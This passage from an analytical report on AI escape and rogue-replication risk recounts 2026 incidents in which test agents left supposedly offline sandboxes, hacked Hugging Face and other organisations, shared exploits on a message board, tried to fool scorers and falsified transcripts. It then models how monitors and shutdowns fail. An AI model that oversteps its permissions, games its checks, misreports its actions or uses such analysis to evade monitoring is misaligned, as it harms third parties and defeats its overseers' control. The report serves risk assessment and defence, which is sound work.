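It also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the test as outside it. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, warned that the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that similar behaviour remained undiscovered.

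Suppose an agent recognises nine tests out of ten and makes only clumsy attempts in those. A record of 300 catches then contains just 30 trials of its real behaviour, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 9.5%. If it recognises every test, the record gives no limit. Testers can reduce this problem by attacking the monitor themselves or by using a model that they have trained to try its best. In 2026, outside testers looking for weaknesses found gaps in one developer's internal monitoring.

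## Incidents at AI companies, read step by step

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached the internet from environments the companies believed to be offline. These cases had real defenders, so they show how long people took to notice an agent and stop it. No published account reports that a model copied weights.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

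Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into its production systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, without the classifiers that normally block hacking.

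The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access. They could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and a previously unknown flaw in that server gave them a way out. OpenAI at first concluded that the agents wanted the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that they were mainly looking for ways to fool the automated scorer.

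The table follows the timeline in the technical report that OpenAI published later.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet | July 8, 00:06 | |
| An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face access tokens | July 10, 09:41 | 58 hours |
| A Hugging Face server reveals internal credentials | July 11, 04:38 | 19 hours |
| An agent runs commands on a production server | July 11, 16:07 | 11 hours |
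| Agents have administrator access to several groups of servers | Early on July 12 | Under 13 hours |
| Agents download private source code | July 13, 00:50 | More than 19 hours |
| OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert | July 19, 12:03 | 6.5 days |
| OpenAI begins stopping the test runs | July 19, 17:37 | 5.6 hours |

Most steps took the agents half a day or more, so a defender who responded within a few hours could have stopped them before the next step. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents lost access on July 13, about two and a half days after entering. That is far shorter than Mandiant's median of 14 days, but the agents had already downloaded the source code. They had moved through the network over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one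 reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Safeguards on commercial AI models also blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attack logs, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself.

Some of the times remain uncertain. Hugging Face dates the agents' first administrator-level command on an outside machine to 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI dates its first confirmed administrator access, apparently on the same machine, to 11:34 that day. Step times estimated from such a timeline could be wrong by several hours.

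### Alerts that did not stop the agents

OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board on the package server, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, the day after agents gained administrator control of that server, a monitoring tool reported network scanning. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it.

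The agents kept control of the server for another eight days, until their activity crashed it. Responders then found the compromise, took the server offline and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on July 7, but OpenAI had closed only one branch of an OR node, and just after midnight on July 8 agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

In June, the monitoring tool raised an alert, but the reviewers wrongly judged it harmless. The term $v$ in the miss-rate formula represents their judgment. They may have dismissed the alert because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that resembles an attack.

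On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. It did not yet know that its own models had caused the breach. The July 19 alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that any agent used those credentials to disable the monitoring, but its slow response gave them the chance to. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

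The clean-up was also slow. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts and six workloads that the agents had created. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down every version of the research model's family, but on July 29 it found another one running. OpenAI had started that version itself, so it was not a rogue copy. Finding every running version still took more than a week, even though OpenAI controlled all the machines involved.

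OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been early enough if responders had taken five and a half hours, as they did on July 19, but the alert would have made no difference if they had judged it as their colleagues judged the one on June 27.

### A chain shared by hundreds of agents

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but METR found that about 1,200 communicated through the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. METR also found that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the same title that one agent designed a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal files, and that hundreds of others were using it within hours.

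No single agent therefore had to complete the whole chain. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each of 50 agents has a 5% chance of passing any one of them. If the agents work alone, at least one finishes with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.05^5)^{50}\approx 0.0016\%$$

If each agent makes one attempt at every step, and a success by any of them lets all of them continue, the probability is

$$\bigl(1-0.95^{50}\bigr)^5\approx 67\%$$

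The message board worked like the saved milestones in Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' calculation, except that progress passed between agents, and even between models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on July 19 a different internal model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential.

Retries mattered too. Hugging Face found that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed (Fortune, 2026). If each action had independently carried even a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering an effective alert, the chance of at least one such alert would have been 83%.

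Any of the 1,200 agents might also have given warning by reporting the others. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), investigators found only a handful that considered telling a human.

Many of the agents had the same reason to cheat. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have not been solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with unsolved tasks were more likely to look for a way out and more likely to benefit from what others had found, so their attempts were far from independent.

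### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) described three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic later found a fourth. Irregular had built all the test environments, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet, although the prompts told Claude it had no access.

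Anthropic says the models did not "escape" their environment, according to a correction in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. The agents did not have to break out, so the success rate for leaving the sandbox was one in the product formula.

| Model | Runs | What the agent did | What interrupted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Not reported |
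| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and took credentials and production data | Nothing, even after it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then used credentials stolen from a security company | The software registry removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |

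Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so the live monitoring that Anthropic added later would have left hours to intervene. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The registry's automatic checks were the only outside defence known to have acted, and they removed the package after 15 systems had run it.

When Anthropic reran the research model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most cases. Its original decision to stop was therefore not typical and may have been luck.

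Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. An analyst who coded the causes in August would have had to revise that coding.

### How Anthropic found them

Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on July 23, only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. It found three incidents the next day among 141,006 test runs, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

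For the first search, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to gather the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing records for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, from January. The scan had never read those transcripts, so it could not flag the incident. This was a failure of coverage, the term $c$ in the miss-rate formula.

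The search of about 481 million transcripts described earlier then found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Ecologists have a way to estimate how many animals two surveys both missed, and an analyst could try it here. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of incidents each search found, and $n_{12}$ is the number that both found, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1\,n_2}{n_{12}}=\frac{3\times 4}{3}=4$$

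The estimate that no incidents remain undiscovered assumes that the two searches were independent. Both depended on AI, however, and Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before the larger search. The true total would be higher if there were incidents of a kind that both searches tend to miss.

Anthropic's new offline monitors missed only one incident in testing, the Mythos 5 case, which shows how such a blind spot can arise. The model had repeatedly and mistakenly written in its reasoning that its environment was a simulation, and this led the monitor to conclude that the harm was not real.

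### The September pause

According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an OpenAI research model reached the live internet during training on September 20. OpenAI had routed the model's traffic to a stored copy of the web, but the model got out through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. The model then used a public chatbot service.

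Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within about 15 minutes. An automatic system should then have stopped the run, but it failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

Detection was fast in this case, but the response was slow. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity, and expected teams to pause any activity they could not clear within another 30. The September alert easily met the first target, but the run lasted about 2 hours and 45 minutes. Detecting the breach twice as fast would have shortened the run by seven or eight minutes, while a working shutdown would have shortened it by two and a half hours.

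For comparison, Palisade's unattended chain of three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. A failed shutdown can therefore last as long as several replications. Palisade's chain used open-weight models and deliberately weakened machines, so it doesn't show that the September agent could have done the same.

OpenAI stopped the affected run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and done further security testing. OpenAI explained that its safety case, the documented argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model was able to reach the internet, and although monitoring detected this, detection alone did not stop the run.

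### How far the agents got on the replication tree

| Subgoal | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, four incidents | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Obtain compute | Ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained administrator control of others | Broke into systems at several organisations | None reported |
| Install and run a copy | None reported | None reported | None reported |
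| Persist | Left control scripts and administrator accounts | None reported | None reported |
| Repeat | Extended the control script to more servers, without a model | None reported | None reported |

OpenAI's list of what the agents took from Hugging Face includes credentials, four private code repositories and benchmark data, but no model weights. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models. Anthropic says that in the three incidents it first disclosed, Claude did not exfiltrate itself or deliberately try to escape.

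The empty cells mark steps that nobody has reported an agent attempting. The agents were pursuing their assigned tasks, and copying themselves would not obviously have helped. An analyst who counted these cases as failed replications would underestimate the success rates $s_i$ for those steps.

In July, the agents' reasoning kept running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could cut off the agents by stopping its own test runs. A script on each compromised Hugging Face server fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds. This was the command-and-control phase, which a self-contained replica can skip.

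The activity inside OpenAI was closer to what METR calls a rogue deployment. Agents created unauthorised workloads and administrator accounts on computers that could be valuable for running a model. But OpenAI does not report that any of those workloads contained a copy of a model.

### One missing barrier in many runs

In all three cases, the developer treated an environment as offline when it had a path to the internet. The path was a flaw in a package server in one case, an open connection in another and a gap in a filter in the third. Each weakness was in a component that could serve many runs, so it was a common cause of the kind described earlier.

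Suppose each of 1,000 runs has, on average, a 0.1% chance of reaching the internet. If the runs are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets out, and when any do, it is usually only one or two. If the risk instead comes from a single configuration error that opens every run at once, there is a 99.9% chance that none get out and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 are open. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, 1,000 clean runs amount to only one independent trial. By the rule for clean records, the chance of such an error could still be as high as 95%.

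A false belief that an environment is sealed can also weaken detection. After its incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had neither verified that the sandboxes were sealed nor set up adequate live monitoring of the tests. An analyst therefore could not treat the barrier and the monitoring as independent defences and multiply their miss rates. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion and called for overlapping, independent controls.

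### Why the cases do not give rates

These cases show that attempts can depend on one another and that defenders can lose hours or days between an alert and a response. They cannot show how often agents break out, because undetected incidents are missing, as they are in Mandiant's data.

Companies are more likely to discover agents that crash a server, as OpenAI's did in July, than agents that don't. Suppose that ten noisy incidents and ten quiet ones occur, and that companies discover 90% of the noisy ones but only 10% of the quiet ones. They will know of nine noisy incidents and one quiet one, so agents will seem to be almost always conspicuous, although half of the incidents were quiet.

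Disclosures also lead to other disclosures. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach after Hugging Face had published it, and Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure. A cluster of known incidents in one summer may therefore partly reflect more searching. Recent delays between incident and disclosure also look too short, because a recent incident that will take a year to surface is not in the data yet.

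Even for the known cases, a meaningful rate can't be calculated, because Anthropic has not published the number of runs in which Claude could reach the internet. Seven runs out of about 141,000 is roughly one in 20,000, but most of those runs may never have had an open connection, and the fourth incident came from transcripts outside the original scan.

The tests also differed from ordinary use because agents were told to hack and the companies had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. A rate from these tests could therefore be far too high for customers' agents, though it may be more accurate for an agent that someone has deliberately released without safeguards.

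The records may also contain errors. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it appear that they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both claims could be right if those logs differ from the transcripts METR read. METR also had to delegate much of its reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

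Replays can supply some of the missing rates, because researchers know how many times they ran them. In Anthropic's simulated version of a hacking test with no solution inside its permitted scope, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

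## Expert estimates and numerical risk models

Nobody has measured how often agents try to replicate, how often a defended network stops them, or how much harm a surviving copy would do. Analysts who need to assess the risk have to ask experts for numerical estimates or argue in words for a rating such as "low".

### A fault tree without numbers

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree, the kind of diagram that RepliBench later adapted. The tree models a scenario in which an AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, gains a decisive advantage over humanity and uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe.

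An AND node at the top joins two branches, and each branch needs three conditions:

- The AI gains a decisive advantage (AND): self-improvement to that level is possible, people build an AI capable of it, and containment fails.
- The AI acts unsafely (AND): people fail to give it safe goals, it does not adopt safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it.

OR nodes appear lower down. For example, people could build the AI from a new design or by emulating a human brain, and emulation requires three steps to succeed. Self-copying appears only briefly, as something an AI might do on its way to superintelligence.

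In two places, Barrett and Baum did not know which kind of node to draw. They listed four safety measures that developers could build in beforehand, but could not tell whether any one of them would be enough or all four were necessary. They marked the node "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each reading a probability. Choosing the wrong node can cause a large error that better estimates for the four measures would not correct. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, safety fails 6% of the time when one working measure is enough, and 94% of the time when all four have to work.

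Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because rigorous estimates would have required far more research. They argued that the tree was still useful for showing which early events to watch and where interventions would act. They linked interventions to each of the lowest nodes separately, because an intervention such as a review board might restrain one kind of project and overlook another.

### SaferAI's models of human attackers

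In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI built nine quantitative models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). In all nine, people carry out the attack with help from AI. None covers rogue replication, but the method could be applied to it.

Each model estimates the expected harm per year as a product of four factors:

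$$\text{harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of success at each ATT&CK tactic the attack needs. The researchers left out any tactic whose failure would not clearly end the attack. They sometimes set defence evasion to 100%, because an attacker's skill at it already raises the probabilities of the other steps. They first used past incidents and expert review to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task.

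No data connect benchmark scores to real attacks, so the second step depends on judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends this approach for risks without precedent and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert estimates for power plants. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, covering ten factors for each of five benchmark tasks.

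That was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios. For those, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

### How the models handle dependence

The models are Bayesian networks, so they can represent links between steps. Murray and colleagues asked for the probability of each tactic given success at the previous tactic and a particular benchmark score:

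$$P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

The benchmark score $B$ accounts for the AI's general skill, which affects every step, but not for other shared factors, such as a poorly maintained network that makes every step easy.

Conditioning on the previous step alone is exact if nobody can pass that step without having passed all the earlier ones. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that tactics can occur in a different order or more than once, and an expert may think only about the step just before. In the earlier example of shared skill, half of the agents passed each of five steps with a probability of 0.9 and half with 0.3. An expert who conditions only on the previous step would estimate 60% for the first step and 75% for each of the others:

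$$0.6 \times 0.75^4 = 19\%$$

This is much closer to the true 29.6% than the 7.8% obtained by treating the steps as independent, but it is still too low.

When a tactic has alternative techniques, the models use the OR formula for independent events, or a "CHOICE" node if the attacker can try only one. The CHOICE node is useful for modeling replication because a failed attempt on one route may end the campaign.

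Experts' opinions are also correlated across steps, since someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the rest. Murray and colleagues combined the estimates with Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each factor from an expert's stated range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. They took all the values in each draw from the same expert. Averaging the experts' estimates at each step before multiplying would make the product too low, just as averaging over agents of different skill does.

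### What the estimates showed

In the models, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. AI that could solve every benchmark task raised it further. No single factor accounted for the increase across scenarios, so counting only the probability of success would miss part of the effect. Among the tactics, AI tended to help most with initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage, though this varied widely.

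The two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce harm, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, may partly reflect the estimation method. For quantities such as the damage per attack, the researchers fitted a distribution whose mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

where $a$ is the lowest value, $m$ the most likely and $b$ the highest. With values of 1, 2 and 21, the mean is 5. If the highest value falls to 3, the mean falls to 2, although the most likely value hasn't changed. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the mean in this way. Their written reasons also suggested that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers.

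On the one scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The overall increase in risk based on the human estimates was sometimes more than ten times as large, so the results for the other eight scenarios may be too low. Agreement among the simulated experts is weak evidence because all five came from one language model and could share its mistakes.

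The human experts were inconsistent too. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and consider comparisons between scenarios more useful.

A similar model of replication would also lack a usable baseline. These models express AI's effect as a multiple of the harm without AI, but Murray and colleagues note that for a kind of attack that does not yet occur, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are zero. Any multiple of zero is zero, so experts would have to estimate the rate of replication attempts directly. The models also leave out how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks. Spread between systems is the main concern with replication, but each model treats an attack as ending at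 its target. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that attacks can cascade across connected systems.

### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

METR took a qualitative approach in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which concerns agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusions, which describe the situation in February and March 2026:

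| Could agents do this? | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Start a minimal rogue deployment | Plausibly, and they plausibly had a motive |
| Hide a large one from an active investigation | No |
| Make one withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down | No |

METR based the first answer partly on how agents behaved on hard tasks, where they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, omits METR's "plausibly" and says models now have the means, motive and opportunity. METR's more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

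The two negative answers rest on an informal version of the kill-chain argument. As 80,000 Hours explains it, to last for weeks an agent must do many things right without one catastrophic mistake, and then survive an investigation in which all the records must be consistent. The agents were good at tasks they could retry with quick feedback, and much worse at tasks where a failed attempt was risky. In the retry formula, hiding is a step with a high $d$, so an agent that succeeds mainly through persistence loses its advantage there.

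METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring. He judged that it would probably not catch any given rogue action by a deeply misaligned model. But achieving anything significant would take many actions, and he estimated that the company would catch the model within a few days, or at most weeks. This is one of the few expert estimates of how long it would take to detect a rogue agent. If detection took three days on average and the detection rate were constant, an agent would have a 1.4% chance of being caught in any given hour. An agent that could steal model weights in one hour would then usually succeed, even though the company would soon discover it.

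METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The incident at OpenAI that July is consistent with METR's answers, because the agents' unauthorised workloads and accounts did not survive the company's effort to remove them. But those agents were not trying to build a lasting deployment, so the incident is weak evidence of how well a determined agent would have done.

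### The claims in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, on its models up to July 15, covers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. Two are a model copying itself outside the company and a rogue deployment persisting inside it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February.

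The report reaches this rating by adding up the risks from several kinds of misalignment. For each kind, it multiplies how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how likely the safeguards are to fail, describing each factor in words rather than numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood and harm | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Certainly exists, but expected harm is low | Low |
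| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Expected harm is low | Low |

Anthropic also argues that its list of eight pathways is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately planted misalignment is low.

A product of probabilities is hard to check when its factors are given in words. If "low" can mean anything from 1% to 10%, the product of two low factors can be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. A reader also cannot tell whether a change from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

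The factors also depend on one another. The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to defeat the oversight Anthropic relies on. The argument that severe misalignment is unlikely depends on this claim, because Anthropic's main evidence is that it has looked for such misalignment and not found it. The argument that safeguards would work also depends on it. The next table uses made-up values to show the effect of this dependence.

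| | If the first claim is true (90%) | If it is false (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe unknown misalignment exists | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Safeguards fail to stop it | 5% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Both | 0.05% | 16% | 1.6% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.36%, less than a quarter of the true 1.6%. Almost all of the risk comes from the case where the first claim is false, so better evidence for that claim would help more than further arguments for the others.

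Anthropic supports its rating of "very unlikely" with four arguments. Earlier models with similar training showed no severe misalignment. Models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned were easy to spot. Misalignment would be unlikely to appear in use without any sign during training. And the company has tested its assessments against models that recognise a test. These arguments overlap, since three of them depend on misalignment leaving visible signs. If several searches would miss the same cases, finding nothing in all of them is little more informative than finding nothing in one. From an initial 10%, one clean search reduces the chance of misalignment to 1.1% if the search would have caught 90% of cases, but only to 5.3% if it would have caught half.

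The argument from deliberately trained models is the most independent of the four, but these models may be a poor guide to misalignment that arises by accident. Anthropic says it has been less confident in this argument since the Hugging Face incident.

Anthropic argues that, for most harms, a misaligned model would have to try many times, monitoring would cover many of the attempts, the company would detect at least one, and it would then act. This defense is a chain that requires all four steps to hold. It works less well against replication, because a single successful theft of the weights is permanent. Anthropic therefore addresses irreversible threats separately and concludes that it would probably mitigate them before they caused harm.

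METR's and Anthropic's assessments are not fully independent. METR considered monitoring likely to work because the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and Anthropic devoted an appendix of its February report to the models' limited ability to reason opaquely. If a future model could plan a theft without writing the plan down, both assessments would lose support.

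### The multiple-stage fallacy

A forecaster can make almost any outcome look improbable by listing many stages it must go through, giving each a modest probability and multiplying the probabilities together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

His main example is a forecast from August 2015. The statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each:

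$$0.5^6 \approx 1.6\%$$

By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 74%.

Yudkowsky says three habits make multi-stage estimates too low. Forecasters judge a late stage by what they believe today, without updating on the success of every earlier stage. They treat stages as necessary when there is a way around them. They also avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a sceptic can keep lowering the result by adding stages.

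Giving each of Barrett and Baum's six conditions a 50% chance and multiplying produces the same 1.6%, but the conditions are not independent. Barrett and Baum cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nobody could deter an AI that already had a decisive advantage. If he is right, the last condition is nearly certain once the AI has that advantage, and the result doubles to about 3%.

Tests of AI agents show that the correct probability of success at each step can be very high. Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on The Last Ones in three of ten runs. An expert who guessed 80% for each step would have predicted success in 0.08% of runs, and a guess of 90% would have given 3.4%. Matching the observed 30% takes an average of 96% per step, which few people would have guessed in advance.

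### Is it really a fallacy?

The Trump forecast is weaker evidence than it seems. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style article on the Alignment Forum, calls the fallacy "purported" and acknowledges that a low probability may have been reasonable in 2015. Replacing Silver's 25% for the last two stages with the market's 74% raises his forecast only to 4.6%. The example is also a single forecast that failed, and showing that such forecasts are usually too low would require collecting many of them, including those for events that never happened.

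Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because they seemed much less likely. He asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a participant in a forecasting tournament recalled that the top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

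Multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct answer by the chain rule, so the dispute is about whether people can estimate those probabilities correctly. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post whose author is 75% confident that its claims are largely correct, argues that the resulting estimates are too low even when people try to condition on earlier steps. This may be because, as in the example of shared skill, an expert asked about the fifth step pictures an average agent and answers 60%, when the true rate for agents that have passed the first four steps is 89%. It may help to have the expert describe such an agent before giving a number.

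Adding the OR branches corrects a different error, which made Højmark and colleagues' products too low even with true conditional rates. SaferAI's models can still contain this error because they allow alternative techniques within a tactic but only one overall path per attack.

Adding routes can also push an estimate too high. Ten independent routes with a 20% chance each give an 89% chance that at least one works, so someone who wants an alarming figure can keep adding routes, just as a sceptic can lower the figure by adding stages. Multiplying stages can also exaggerate the risk when the defender is the one who must complete them all. If an analyst gives each of the four links in Anthropic's chain a cautious 50% chance, the result implies that the company stops only 6% of misaligned models.

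Errors in the success rates can also make replication look too easy. In Zhao's tests, and in Zhou and Freeman's, models did worse on whole sequences than their results on single steps implied. An analyst therefore can't correct the product of the step success rates just by raising it.

End-to-end data provide a better check. If someone had given each of the nine steps in Palisade's first hop a 50% chance of success, the product would have been 0.2%, about a hundredth of the 19% that Air and colleagues observed. That result cannot correct a model's miss rates, because Palisade's targets were undefended. Checking those rates would require running complete replication attempts against a staffed defence and counting how many it stopped.

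## Where added monitoring lowers the risk most

An analyst can compare defences without trusting any of the absolute estimates. Under the product formula for a simple chain, halving the miss rate at any one detection point halves the risk, regardless of that point's position.

The answer changes if the defender counts improvements in percentage points. Lowering a step's miss rate from 80% to 79% cuts the risk by 1.25%, while lowering it from 10% to 9% cuts the risk by 10%. An extra point of detection therefore lowers the risk most where detection is already best, because it removes a larger share of the attacks that still get through. That point may also cost more, so the defender has to compare prices too.

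### Importance and cut sets

Reliability engineers rank components with an index that the mathematician Zygmunt Birnbaum introduced in the late 1960s. The Birnbaum importance of a monitor is the difference between the risk with the monitor switched off and the risk with the monitor working perfectly:

$$I_i = P(\text{success} \mid m_i = 1) - P(\text{success} \mid m_i = 0)$$

In a chain, one perfect monitor stops every attack, so the second term is zero and the importance is the current risk divided by $m_i$. With branches, the second term is usually above zero because the agent can take a branch that avoids the monitor. The index works for steps as well as monitors. The table applies it to an agent that has a 50% chance of obtaining the weights and can then rent or hijack a machine, each with a 40% chance of success.

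| Step | Risk if the step always works | Risk if the step is blocked | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | 64% | 0% | 64 points |
| Rent a machine | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Hijack a machine | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

One point off the success rate for obtaining weights is worth more than twice as much as one point off either route to compute.

Importance ranks single controls but doesn't show whether a set of controls blocks every route. An analyst needs the cut sets that Matsuoka uses, which are combinations of controls that together do so. A cut set is minimal if dropping any one control reopens a route. This small tree has two minimal cut sets, one that blocks access to the weights and one that blocks both renting and hijacking. If the weights are public, only the second remains, and even a perfect identity check at every rental company would leave hijacking open.

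### What makes position matter

When an agent can retry, added monitoring helps most at the step where the agent fails most often. Suppose a monitor catches 5% of attempts. By the retry formula, an agent that succeeds in half of its attempts gets past the monitored step 91% of the time, and one that succeeds in 2% of attempts gets past it 29% of the time. Doubling the detection rate to 10% lowers the first figure only to 83%, but the second to 17%.

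Added monitoring also lowers the risk more at a step that every hop repeats than at one that happens only once. An agent steals the weights of a closed model once, but each new copy has to find a machine, get in and install the next copy. Halving the miss rate for the theft halves the chance that a line of copies gets through three hops unnoticed, while halving it at a step in every hop cuts that chance to an eighth of what it was. If the copies are multiplying, added monitoring helps most where it brings the reproduction number below one.

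Alerts at the early steps give a team more time to respond. If the team needs six hours, an alert on the first day of a ten-day transfer leaves plenty of time, but an alert when the agent starts installing the model may leave less than an hour. After the weights have left, stopping the agent that took them does not remove the copy.

### A thousand alerts a day

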